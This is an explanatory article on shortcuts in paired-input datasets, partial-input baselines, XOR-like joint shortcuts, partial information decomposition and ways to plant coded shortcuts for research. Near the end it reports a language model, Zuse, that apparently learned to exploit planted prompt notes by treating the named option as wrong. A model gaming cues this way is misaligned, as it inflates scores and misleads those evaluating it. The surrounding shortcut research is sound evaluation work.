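# Shortcuts that exist only in the combination of paired inputs, and how to detect them

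## Paired inputs, shortcuts and partial-input baselines

In machine learning, a paired input is an example with two parts, such as two sentences or a question and an image, that share one label. Researchers use paired inputs to test understanding, because the label should depend on how the two parts relate. But these datasets often contain patterns that let a model predict the label without the intended reasoning. The usual check is to train a model on one part alone and measure how well it predicts the label. This detects patterns within that part, but not patterns that exist only in the combination of the two.

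### Three tasks with paired inputs

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," their instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

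In paraphrase detection, the parts are again two sentences, and the label indicates whether they mean the same thing. Quora Question Pairs, a common dataset for the task, has about 400,000 pairs of real questions. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, give the example of "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", which use the same words but are not paraphrases.

Visual question answering pairs an image with a question about it, and the answer serves as the label. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. The answers are free text, but most are so short that a model can treat the task as classification over the thousand or so most common answers. For example, the label for "What color is the banana?" is "yellow" if the photo shows a ripe banana and "green" if it shows an unripe one.

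### Shortcuts and artifacts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts a dataset's labels but is unrelated to the skill the task should test, so a model that relies on it fails on data where the pattern no longer holds. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with bird photographs. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a classifier can label most photographs correctly from the background but misclassify a landbird standing by a lake. That correlation exists in the world, while others, called artifacts, come from the way people collected the data and become shortcuts when a model uses them.

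Visual question answering has both kinds. Most bananas are yellow, so a model can usually answer a question about a banana's color without the image. The question writers could also see the image, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when the image showed one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "yes" is the answer to 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock", and that answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%.

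The artifacts in SNLI come from crowd workers who had to write three sentences quickly. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, identified some of their habits. To contradict a caption, workers often negated it, so a woman who sells bamboo sticks became a woman who "is not taking money for any of her sticks". For a neutral sentence they added a purpose ("to help provide for her family"), and for an entailed one they dropped details such as gender or exact number. The words "animal" and "outdoors" were signs of entailment, quite possibly because the sample answer in the instructions contained them.

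None of these sentences has the wrong label, so reading through the data does not expose the problem. Bowman and colleagues sent about 57,000 pairs to four further annotators each, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels agreed. Someone who compares "Nobody is in a pool" with "A boy in a large pool" will agree that the pair is a contradiction. The problem appears only when phrases are counted across the dataset. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 hypotheses in the SNLI training data, all labeled contradiction. "Is sleeping" occurs in 3,737, of which 86% are labeled contradiction. A learning algorithm picks up whatever recurs across the whole dataset, while people judge examples one by one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading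 Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, conclude that human inspection of individual examples cannot catch artifacts.

### The partial-input baseline

The standard tool for finding artifacts is therefore another learning algorithm. A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only one part of each example, both in training and in testing. Feng and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps:

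1. Choose the part of the input to keep, for instance the hypothesis.
2. Remove the other part from every example in the training set and the test set, and leave the labels as they are.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

Step 3 requires a new model. A model trained on full pairs may fail on a hypothesis alone simply because its training included no such inputs, and that failure would be poor evidence about the dataset. The natural comparison for the final accuracy is the score from always predicting the most common label.

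Early results came from questions about images. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), the best model without images reached 17.15% accuracy on the DAQUAR dataset, compared with 19.43% for the best model with them. People answering without the images reached only 7.86%, so the model had presumably learned which answers are common in the dataset. On the larger VQA dataset, Goyal and colleagues obtained 48.21% from the question alone. Always answering "yes" gave 27.38%, and the best model that also saw the image reached 60.36%.

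The result was more awkward for NLI, because a hypothesis alone should not reveal how it relates to a premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a text classifier that uses single words and two-word sequences, on only the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from many genres, it scored 53.9% on genres that also occur in the training data and 52.3% on others, while guessing the most common label scored about 35%. In the same year, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reported that a hypothesis-only model clearly beat this guessing baseline on six of ten NLI datasets.

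Hypothesis-only scores on the old datasets have changed little in eight years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran a simple hypothesis-only classifier and got 54.3% on MultiNLI. It scored only 42.0–43.1% on the three rounds of ANLI, a dataset for which annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models, and 47.7% on RTE, a two-label dataset where chance is 50%. The problem is worse when language models write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, then trained BERT, a widely used language encoder, on the resulting hypotheses alone. It scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written SNLI. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption with the phrase "swimming in a pool", which occurs more than 10,000 times in the training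 set of 133,629 pairs built from its hypotheses.

### What a high score proves

A high score from a partial-input baseline shows that some rule using only one part of the input predicts the labels of unseen test examples well above the rate of the most common label. A model can therefore do that well on the dataset without doing the task. How damaging this is depends on the task. In NLI the label names a relation between two sentences, so Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, describe the ideal dataset as one whose label depends on the pair but is independent of either sentence alone. Visual question answering cannot fully meet that standard, because someone who knows the usual colour of bananas can beat chance without seeing the image.

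The score is also only a lower bound on how well the label can be predicted from the one part. On SNLI, a small ELECTRA model reached 61.6% from the hypothesis alone in Román Jaimes's experiment, fastText reached 67.0%, and the larger RoBERTa model of Saxon and colleagues reached 71.6%. The dataset was the same each time, so the higher scores came from better classifiers. Román Jaimes argues that NLI models should have to beat the hypothesis-only score instead of the 33.3% expected from guessing. By that measure, the small ELECTRA model's 89.4% with both sentences is a gain of about 28 points instead of 56. This is a sensible way to read a leaderboard, but only a test of the model itself can show whether it uses the giveaway phrases when it receives both sentences.

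### From a low score to a clean dataset

A score near chance is harder to interpret. Researchers have often treated it as a certificate that the dataset is sound, or at least difficult. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A model that learns from one part of the input scores no better than chance.
2. If that part contained a pattern that predicts the label, the model would have learned it.
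3. So that part contains no such pattern.
4. Any shortcut in the dataset would have to lie in a single part.
5. So, once each part has passed the check, the dataset contains no shortcut, and a model that scores well on it must be doing the task.

Gururangan and colleagues also used the baseline to sort individual test examples. They called the ones fastText classified correctly "easy" and the rest "hard", ran full models on both groups, and published the hard subset. DIIN, one of the strongest NLI models of the time, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. But 72.7% reflects the model's real ability at inference only if the hard examples contain no shortcuts of their own. Gururangan and colleagues warned of one way a new shortcut could arise, though it too involves only a word in the hypothesis. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted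 from the training data, the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset about how a described situation continues, used the same reasoning during construction. Its makers selected answer options that a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers could not tell apart, and took the classifiers' failure as evidence of difficulty. BERT, with the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues see this as a sign that such a procedure can produce data just difficult enough to defeat the classifiers used in it. BERT's success shows that the earlier failures were a poor measure of difficulty, but it does not prove that SWAG contains a shortcut, since BERT may simply have been better at the task. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding a simple distracting sentence to the passage drastically lowers the scores of leading models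 on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about text passages. SQuAD still passed when Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton tested it with partial inputs a year later.

Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) still draw this inference in *SEA-NLI*, which presents an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Given only the hypothesis, two language models scored between 21% and 29% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while random guessing gives about 33%. The researchers conclude that the dataset "requires the model to reason over the premise-hypothesis pair". One weakness is that they seem to have prompted existing models rather than training new ones on the hypotheses, and a model cannot exploit patterns specific to a dataset it was never trained on. A model that answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would get an F1 of about 17% on a balanced three-label set, whatever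 artifacts the hypotheses contain.

That violates the assumption in line 2 that the baseline would have found any pattern that existed. The assumption can also fail when the baseline is properly trained. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a question-only classifier on BioASQ, which pairs biomedical yes/no questions with evidence passages, and it did no better than always giving the most common answer. But large language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passages, most likely because they had already learned the answers. A stronger baseline can fix this kind of failure.

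A stronger baseline cannot repair line 4, because a partial-input baseline tests only for patterns visible in the part it receives. Its failure is not evidence about patterns across the pair. In the SEA-NLI paper, Chomphooyod and colleagues also tried a rule that counts how many words the two sentences share, and labels high overlap as entailment, middling overlap as contradiction and low overlap as neutral. It scored 54% on the normal part of the dataset and 40% on the hard part. A model given only the hypothesis could not apply this rule, which needs both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found a similar pattern in SNLI, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, against 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. In these cases one sentence alone may still contain a little of the information, but Feng and colleagues built a dataset in which a pair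 of inserted tokens reveals every label while neither token alone is enough to identify it.

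## Labels that depend only on the combination of two parts

Two tokens can together reveal a label that neither reveals alone. This can happen when the label depends on how the tokens match and each token occurs equally often with every label. Let A be a feature of the first part of each example, such as whether a premise contains a certain word, let B be a feature of the second part, and let Y be the label. In information theory, the mutual information I(Y;A) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y, in bits, from knowing A. A label that is 0 in half of the examples and 1 in the rest has an uncertainty, or entropy, of 1 bit. If A always determines this label, I(Y;A) is 1 bit. If Y is evenly split for every value of A, I(Y;A) is 0. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) point out in *The mathematical landscape of partial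 information decomposition*, whereas a correlation coefficient can miss a nonlinear relationship.

A joint shortcut is a shortcut that needs features of both parts. It is pure when neither part alone carries any of the information:

- I(Y;A) = 0
- I(Y;B) = 0
- I(Y;A,B) > 0

Here I(Y;A,B) is the information that A and B together give about Y. Liardi and colleagues compare this case to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Someone with only one of the letters learns nothing about the message.

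### Exclusive-or

The simplest pure case is exclusive-or (XOR). A and B are independent coin flips, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

| A | B | Y | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

When A is 0, Y is 0 in one row and 1 in the other, and the same is true when A is 1. Knowing A therefore leaves Y's full bit of uncertainty, so I(Y;A) = 1 − 1 = 0. Likewise, I(Y;B) = 0. A and B together determine Y, so I(Y;A,B) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

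In a two-label NLI dataset, A could be whether the premise mentions a color and B whether the hypothesis does. If the label were "entailment" exactly when both sentences or neither mentioned a color, a model could get every example right without comparing their meanings. Feng and colleagues' inserted tokens apply the same idea to three labels. The features need not be binary. *BioSync* (2026), a paper on combining signals from wearable sensors, includes a simulated test where the class is the sign of the product of two hidden variables, one underlying the heart signal and the other the brain signal. Knowing that the heart variable is positive doesn't help predict the class unless the sign of the brain variable is also known.

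### Why a larger partial-input model does not help

A model given only A is a rule g that assigns a label g(a) to each value a. Its accuracy is the sum, over all values a, of P(A = a) × P(Y = g(a) | A = a). When I(Y;A) is zero, Y is independent of A, so P(Y = g(a) | A = a) equals P(Y = g(a)), which is at most the share of the most common label. The accuracy is a weighted average of these probabilities, so it cannot exceed that share.

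This bound holds for any architecture, number of parameters and amount of training data. Given only one part of an XOR input, the largest language model and a word counter both score 50%, apart from luck on a small test set. The proof assumes that the rest of the part is also uninformative. If some hypotheses also contain giveaway phrases such as "nobody is", a hypothesis-only model will beat chance, but only because of those phrases, and the joint pattern will remain undetected.

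Running a baseline on each part is not enough to detect labels that depend on the combination. Replacing every label in the XOR data with a coin flip leaves each combination of A and Y, and each combination of B and Y, at a quarter of the examples. Analyzing the parts separately therefore cannot distinguish the two datasets, although A and B together determine every label in the original and predict nothing in the new one. In *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data*, Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023) studied what can be learned by adding unlabeled pairs, but could derive only lower and upper bounds on the information that requires both parts. These bounds are useless for XOR, because the unlabeled pairs are two independent coin flips, which are compatible with anything from 0 to 1 bit of such information.

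### Why a linear model also misses XOR

A model needs both parts to compute XOR, but an additive model fails even with both. An additive model scores each part separately and predicts 1 if the sum, f(A) + g(B), is above some threshold. Linear models are a special case. To compute XOR, an additive model would need f(0) + g(1) and f(1) + g(0) to be above the threshold and f(0) + g(0) and f(1) + g(1) to be below it. This is impossible because the first two sums and the last two have the same total, f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), which would have to be both above and below twice the threshold.

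An additive rule can get at most three of the four rows right, for example by predicting 1 unless A and B are both 0. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, does not learn even that rule, because its loss on XOR is lowest when both weights are zero and every example gets a probability of 50%. A linear classifier on word counts from both sentences is therefore no better at detecting a pure joint shortcut than a partial-input baseline. Adding the product of A and B as an input solves the problem. Neural networks can form such products, but they may not learn them in practice.

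### Combining evidence without a joint pattern

Two parts can also be more informative together than either is alone, even when there is no joint pattern. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip and A and B are noisy copies of it, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each copy alone carries about 0.28 bits of information about Y. The copies agree in 68% of examples, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. In the other 32% they disagree, and both values of Y are equally likely. Averaged over both cases, I(Y;A,B) is about 0.46 bits.

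This is more than 0.28 but less than twice 0.28, because the copies partly repeat each other. The best possible accuracy from both copies is still 80%, and the second copy only helps a model set its confidence. An additive model can use all of this information, because each copy shifts the odds by a factor of four towards its own value. Two agreeing copies therefore give odds of 16 to 1, and adding the logarithms of the odds always gives the correct probability. The dataset has two single-part shortcuts, and a partial-input baseline on either part would find one of them, with 80% accuracy against a chance level of 50%. With XOR, however, the label that the first feature indicates depends on the value of the second.

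### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a general way to separate these cases, called partial information decomposition (PID). It divides I(Y;A,B) into four amounts. Redundant information (R) is available from either part. Unique information is available from only one part, so there are two such amounts, U<sub>A</sub> and U<sub>B</sub>. Synergistic information, or synergy (S), is available only from both parts together. Three equations link them to mutual information:

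- I(Y;A) = R + U<sub>A</sub>
- I(Y;B) = R + U<sub>B</sub>
- I(Y;A,B) = R + U<sub>A</sub> + U<sub>B</sub> + S

Before PID, the usual measure was a single number, which in one common convention is I(Y;A) + I(Y;B) − I(Y;A,B). In PID terms, this number is redundancy minus synergy (R − S), so it can be negative, and it can be zero even when both are large.

The table gives an example of each kind of information, plus two mixed cases. All amounts are in bits. In the AND example, A and B are independent coin flips and Y is 1 only if both are 1.

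| Example | I(Y;A) | I(Y;B) | I(Y;A,B) | R | U<sub>A</sub> | U<sub>B</sub> | S | Three-way term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: A and B both equal Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique: A equals Y, B is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synergistic: XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies, each 80% right | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
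| AND | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so every PID needs one more definition, usually of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals and no consensus, and theorems show that no measure can have all the properties researchers want. The choice of definition does not affect the pure case as long as the four amounts cannot be negative. If I(Y;A) = 0, then R and U<sub>A</sub> must both be zero. If I(Y;B) = 0 as well, then U<sub>B</sub> must also be zero, and all the information that A and B together carry about Y is synergy.

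The choice of definition matters a lot for mixed cases. The table uses the one from *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013), on which the best-known estimators for machine learning data rely. It defines synergy as the real I(Y;A,B), the information the pair carries about the label, minus the lowest value this could take if A and B were paired differently while the joint distributions of A with Y and of B with Y stayed the same. For the noisy copies, the minimum occurs when both copies are wrong on the same examples, so that B repeats A and the pair carries 0.28 bits. The real pair carries 0.46 bits, so the synergy is 0.18 bits.

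So this definition assigns synergy to a dataset that has no joint pattern, though other definitions do not. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) describes the full range of nonnegative answers. At the low-synergy end of that range, the noisy copies have no synergy, with 0.10 bits redundant and 0.18 bits unique to each copy. For AND, synergy can range from 0.19 to 0.50 bits.

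Van Santen and colleagues also measure how far the data deviate from the most random distribution that matches them on every pair of variables (A with Y, B with Y, and A with B). The last column shows this three-way term. For XOR, every pair of variables looks like two independent coin flips, so the most random match is three independent coin flips, which has 3 bits of entropy. The real data have 2 bits, because A and B determine Y, so the three-way term is 1 bit. It is zero for the noisy copies and for AND. With a two-valued label, the term is zero exactly when an additive model of the log-odds can reproduce the label probabilities, or come arbitrarily close. That makes it a better criterion for a joint shortcut than synergy, and a standard likelihood-ratio test can check whether it differs from zero.

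### Why real shortcuts are usually mixtures

A pure joint pattern requires exact balance, which rarely happens by accident. If A is 1 in 60% of the XOR examples, then Y is 1 in 60% of cases when B is 0 and in 40% when B is 1. A model that sees only B can now reach 60% accuracy, although the labeling rule has not changed. B alone carries only 0.03 bits of information about Y, and the other 0.97 bits are still synergy. A partial-input baseline that scores somewhat above chance may therefore be detecting a small part of a much larger joint pattern.

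Natural patterns are rarely even this close to balance. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis depends on both texts, but a short hypothesis is more likely than a long one to consist entirely of words from the premise, so the hypothesis's length alone can carry some of the same information.

Estimates for whole datasets show similar mixtures. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) estimated that version 2.0 of the VQA dataset has 4.92 bits of synergy, 0.79 redundant bits and 0.87 bits unique to one part, which makes synergy 75% of the information. The share was 83% in CLEVR, which has questions about computer-generated scenes. In MOSEI, a dataset of video monologues with sentiment labels, synergy was only 0.04 bits and redundancy was 0.26. Liang, Ling and colleagues attribute the difference to how the parts relate. One can ask "what is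 the color of the car" about many images, so question and image share little until the answer connects them. The words and the video of a monologue come from the same speaker and tend to convey the same sentiment. A good visual question answering dataset should have high synergy, so one cannot tell from these totals how much of it comes from shortcuts.

### Estimating synergy from data

Counting the combinations and applying the formulas works for two binary features, but sentences and images have far too many possible values. Liang, Cheng and colleagues developed two estimators that follow Bertschinger and colleagues' definition. The first, CVX, sorts each part into clusters, counts how often each combination of clusters occurs with each label, and finds the least informative pairing by convex optimization. It can handle about 100 values per variable. The second, BATCH, trains a classifier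 on each part instead of clustering, then uses a neural network to search, in small batches, for the least informative pairing that still agrees with those classifiers.

Both estimators give one set of values for an entire dataset. Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, introduced an estimator called LSMI that gives values for each example:

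1. Train three classifiers, one on each part and one on both, and compare the probability each gives to the correct label with the label's overall frequency. This gives the information about the label from each part and from the pair.
2. Estimate how surprising each part is, both in general and among examples with the same label.
3. Take the smaller of the two general surprises and subtract the smaller of the two surprises given the label. The result is the redundancy.
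4. Use the three PID equations, applied to the single example, to get the unique information and the synergy.

Averaging over examples gives totals for the dataset. LSMI is also much faster than BATCH. On Food-101, a set of food photos with text in 101 categories, LSMI took about 8 minutes and BATCH took more than 16 hours.

Logic gates are the standard check because the right answers are known. Liang, Cheng and colleagues report that CVX and BATCH recovered the exact values for AND, OR and XOR. Yang and colleagues added a little noise to the inputs to make them continuous, and all three estimators found between 0.690 and 0.692 nats of synergy for XOR, against a correct value of 0.693 nats (1 bit). Their OR result is harder to interpret because LSMI matched the reference value of 0.31 bits of redundancy, but its own definition gives 0.56 bits on a gate without noise. The added noise may explain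 some of the gap. XOR avoids this problem because both definitions give 1 bit of synergy.

Success on two binary inputs is weak evidence that a method will work on realistic data. When Liang, Cheng and colleagues generated high-dimensional inputs whose labels required both parts, the true synergy was 0.56 bits, but CVX estimated 0.14 and BATCH 0.15. Both also estimated some redundancy, though there was none. They did correctly rank synergy as the largest of the four amounts. In Yang and colleagues' tests on mixtures of Gaussian distributions, the CVX and BATCH estimates followed the trend but were not close to the true values, while the LSMI estimates were. On real data there is no true value to compare with. For UR-Funny, a dataset for detecting humor in videos, BATCH estimated 0.06 nats of synergy and LSMI 0.24. The two methods define synergy differently, so their estimates could differ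 even if both worked perfectly.

Clustering can hide shortcuts. Inserting a single word barely changes a sentence's meaning, so sentences with and without it will probably land in the same cluster, and the pattern is lost before the estimator runs. Very fine clusters can make even random labels look predictable, because if every combination of clusters occurs only once, each appears to determine its label perfectly. LSMI avoids clusters but depends on its classifiers. If the classifier trained on both parts has not learned an XOR pattern, the estimated synergy will be close to zero. On one set of videos with sound, the estimate ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 nats depending on how Yang and colleagues had trained the model.

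Other estimators assume that the data are Gaussian. According to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), Bertschinger and colleagues' measure was at first practical only for discrete or Gaussian variables, and newer methods extend the Gaussian case to other data by first transforming that data with neural networks. In a test from *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), one input is a signal plus a large disturbance and another is the same signal minus that disturbance. Adding the inputs cancels the disturbance, which produces a lot of synergy, all of which a linear model can use. Van Santen and colleagues prove that the three-way term is always zero for Gaussian variables and stays zero under reversible transformations of the individual variables. A Gaussian estimator can therefore measure synergy from canceled noise but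 cannot represent XOR.

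## How to build a dataset with a label hidden across both parts

Feng and colleagues built two altered versions of SNLI to show that a trivially easy dataset can pass a partial-input check. The first defeats only a hypothesis-only model. The second hides the label from a model given either part alone. With some extra controls, this second design suits any experiment that needs a joint shortcut of known strength.

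### Replacing the premise with the label

For the first version, Feng and colleagues made three copies of every SNLI example in the training and test sets, and labeled one copy entailment, one neutral and one contradiction. They then replaced each copy's premise with the name of its label. For instance, the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" occurs three times, with the premises "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction".

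A hypothesis-only model gets the same input for all three copies, so it gives them the same answer, which is right for only one. Its accuracy is therefore 33.3%, whatever it has learned. Even "nobody is" no longer helps, because every hypothesis that contains it occurs once with each label. A model that also sees the premise can copy the label from it.

But a premise-only model can do that too. In PID terms, all the information is unique to the premise and there is no synergy, so the pattern is a single-part shortcut that goes unnoticed only if nobody checks the premise. People have little reason to check it in ordinary SNLI, because Bowman and colleagues collected one hypothesis per label for each premise. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) estimated that BERT can extract between 0.55 and 0.59 bits from the hypothesis,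 depending on the label, and between −0.02 and 0.03 from the premise. (A negative value means the model did slightly worse than one that ignores the input.) Copying each example three times gives the hypotheses the same label balance that the premises already had.

### Splitting the label between two code words

In the second version, Feng and colleagues added a code word, an artificial token, to each sentence. Premises get A, C or E and hypotheses get B, D or F. These letters are tokens and have nothing to do with the features A and B of the previous section. The two code words together determine the label:

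| Premise word | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

So "A Animals are running" with "B Animals are outdoors" is an entailment. Every label appears once in each row (A, C and E) and once in each column (B, D and F). If all nine pairs are equally common, the three labels are equally likely given any single code word. This grid is a Latin square. There are 12 Latin squares for three labels, and any of them would work as a code.

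The table follows the formula y = (a + b) mod 3, the remainder after dividing a + b by 3. Here y is the label (0 for entailment, 1 for neutral, 2 for contradiction), a is the number of the premise code word (A = 0, E = 1, C = 2), and b is the number of the hypothesis code word (B = 0, D = 1, F = 2). For C and F, the sum is 4 and the remainder is 1, so the label is neutral.

For k labels, the builder uses k code words in each part and sets y = (a + b) mod k. With a fixed, the k values of b give each label exactly once. If a and b are uniform and independent, then:

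- I(Y;a) = log<sub>2</sub> k − log<sub>2</sub> k = 0
- I(Y;b) = log<sub>2</sub> k − log<sub>2</sub> k = 0
- I(Y;a,b) = log<sub>2</sub> k − 0 = log<sub>2</sub> k

With two labels, the rule is XOR and the two parts together give 1 bit of information about the label. Three labels give log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.58 bits, and four give 2 bits. All of this information is synergy. With k labels, each part needs at least k words, because every label must still be possible once the premise word is fixed, and each label needs its own hypothesis word.

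An additive model fails on this code for the same reason it fails on XOR. Over the nine cells, its scores for the correct labels have the same total as its scores for the next labels in the cycle (neutral where entailment is correct, and so on), because both totals count each combination of label and code word once. The correct label therefore cannot score highest in every cell.

To keep the labels of an existing dataset, a builder can draw a uniformly at random for each example with label y, then set b = (y − a) mod k. The premise word is independent of the label because a is drawn without using the label. The hypothesis word is also independent of it, because every value of b is equally likely whatever y is. This holds even when some labels are more common than others. Cryptographers use the same method to split a secret between two people so that neither can learn anything about it alone.

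Many two-token rules leak information about the label through a single token. *Fuse to Forget* (2023), a study of merging trained models, planted several two-token rules in movie reviews, including AND. With coin-flip tokens, each token alone carries the 0.31 bits given in the previous section, but a model that sees only one token still gets 75% accuracy, the same as always answering 0. A partial-input baseline would therefore reveal this leak if scored by the probabilities it assigns, but not if scored by accuracy. If the builder balances the two labels and keeps the three combinations with label 0 equally common, a model that sees only one token can reach 83% accuracy.

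### Artifacts in the original sentences

Feng and colleagues inserted their code words into ordinary SNLI examples and kept the original labels. Neither code word reveals anything about the label by itself, but the hypotheses still contain phrases that hint at it. A hypothesis-only model can therefore ignore the code word and score as well as it did on the original examples. The fastText model of Gururangan and colleagues scored 67.0% on those, well above chance.

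To bring partial-input models down to chance, Feng and colleagues describe a more extreme version in which the training and test sets each contain only the nine code-word pairs. Every code word occurs three times, once with each label, so a partial-input model gets three of nine right. This shows that a shortcut can exist only in the combination of the two parts, but the examples contain no text besides the code words. A model with the full input only has to memorize nine pairs, so its success would not show that it can pick out a code from real sentences.

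Builders can keep the sentences if they replace the true labels. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this with single texts in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) to test methods that highlight important words. For one shortcut, they sampled a text, inserted two tokens in random order and replaced the label with one determined by that order. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on test sets built this way, as expected if only the tokens predict the label.

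The equivalent for SNLI would be to add a random code word to each premise and each hypothesis, and let the two code words together set the label. In a finite dataset, the sentences and labels would still be slightly correlated by chance. To balance them exactly, a builder can include every sentence pair nine times, once for each pair of code words, which would turn SNLI's 550,152 training pairs into about 5 million. Each combination of hypothesis and code word then occurs three times, once with each label. Most of the labels would be wrong for their sentences, so no model could learn inference from this data.

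An experiment on whether models use a code instead of real inference therefore needs the original labels, even though a hypothesis-only model will then score 67% or more. The fair comparison is with the same partial-input model on the unmodified data. If adding code words raises its score, the code is giving away information about the label through one part alone.

### Controls in the training data

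**Uniform pairs.** As with XOR, an imbalance in one part makes the other part informative about the label. If a builder puts A in half of the premises and C and E in a quarter each, and uses the three hypothesis words equally often, half of the examples with B are entailments, half of those with D are neutral and half of those with F are contradictions. A hypothesis-only model can then reach 50%. Using each label's three pairs equally often prevents this and avoids the small accidental imbalances of a random draw.

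When the builder cannot set the features directly, discarding unsuitable examples can have a similar effect. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that see a complete reasoning trace with models that see only its top level. One planted shortcut was whether the answer token's position in the complete trace was odd or even. The researchers generated many candidates and selected them so that the same final value occurred with both odd and even positions, since otherwise a model could have inferred the shortcut from the value. They required that the visible part not be a one-to-one code for the shortcut, which is a weaker condition than independence. For example, a value that occurs with odd positions 90% of the time would meet the condition, but a model that saw this value could still guess the shortcut correctly 90% of the time.

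The builder puts the code in only a share q of the training examples, because if every example contained it, a model could reach perfect accuracy without learning anything about inference. With k labels, a model that uses the code when it is present and guesses otherwise gets q + (1 − q)/k of the examples right. For three equally likely labels and q = 0.3, that is 0.3 + 0.7/3 = 53.3%, and the code words carry an average of 0.3 × 1.58 = 0.48 bits about the label per example.

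The choice of which examples to mark must not depend on the label. If half of the entailments and only a fifth of the other examples carried a code, 30% of all examples would still be marked, but 56% of those would be entailments. A model could then learn to predict entailment from the presence of any code word.

The dataset's builder can set how many examples carry the cue separately from how often the cue is correct. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), 90% of chest X-rays got watermarks and 90% of those watermarks were correct, so 81% of all images had a correct cue and 9% had a wrong one. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for methods that compare neural networks' internal representations, put a special token before every sentence and varied the share of correct cues from 0 to 100%. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026)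 used training sets in which 70% of the labels followed the shortcut and 30% followed the true rule. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) describes a single strength parameter between 0 and 1.

Making a cue wrong more often can make it more informative. With three labels, a code that names the true label in a third of the marked examples gives no information about it. If the code never names the true label, it rules out one label and provides log<sub>2</sub> 3 − 1 = 0.58 bits. *Zuse* (2026) describes a language model whose training had this problem. Its developers trained it to ignore notes in the prompt that recommended an answer, but every planted note named a wrong option. The model followed 0.2% of the notes, down from 37.6%, and its accuracy rose from 75.6% without notes to 81.7% with them. It could have learned that a named option is incorrect.

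The developers then let some notes name the correct option. Accuracy with notes fell to 71.9%, compared with 75.5% without, and the model followed 16.8% of the notes, against a baseline of 9.6%. These figures look worse but are more believable, because a score that improves when misleading cues are added is good evidence of a flaw in how the dataset was built.

Some examples should have a code word in only one part and keep their original label. Otherwise a code word in one part always means there is another in the other part, and a model can tell the marked examples from the rest. Bastings and colleagues inserted single tokens into part of their original data so that models would be less likely to treat the synthetic examples differently. The builder should spread the lone code words evenly over the labels, or they become single-part shortcuts.

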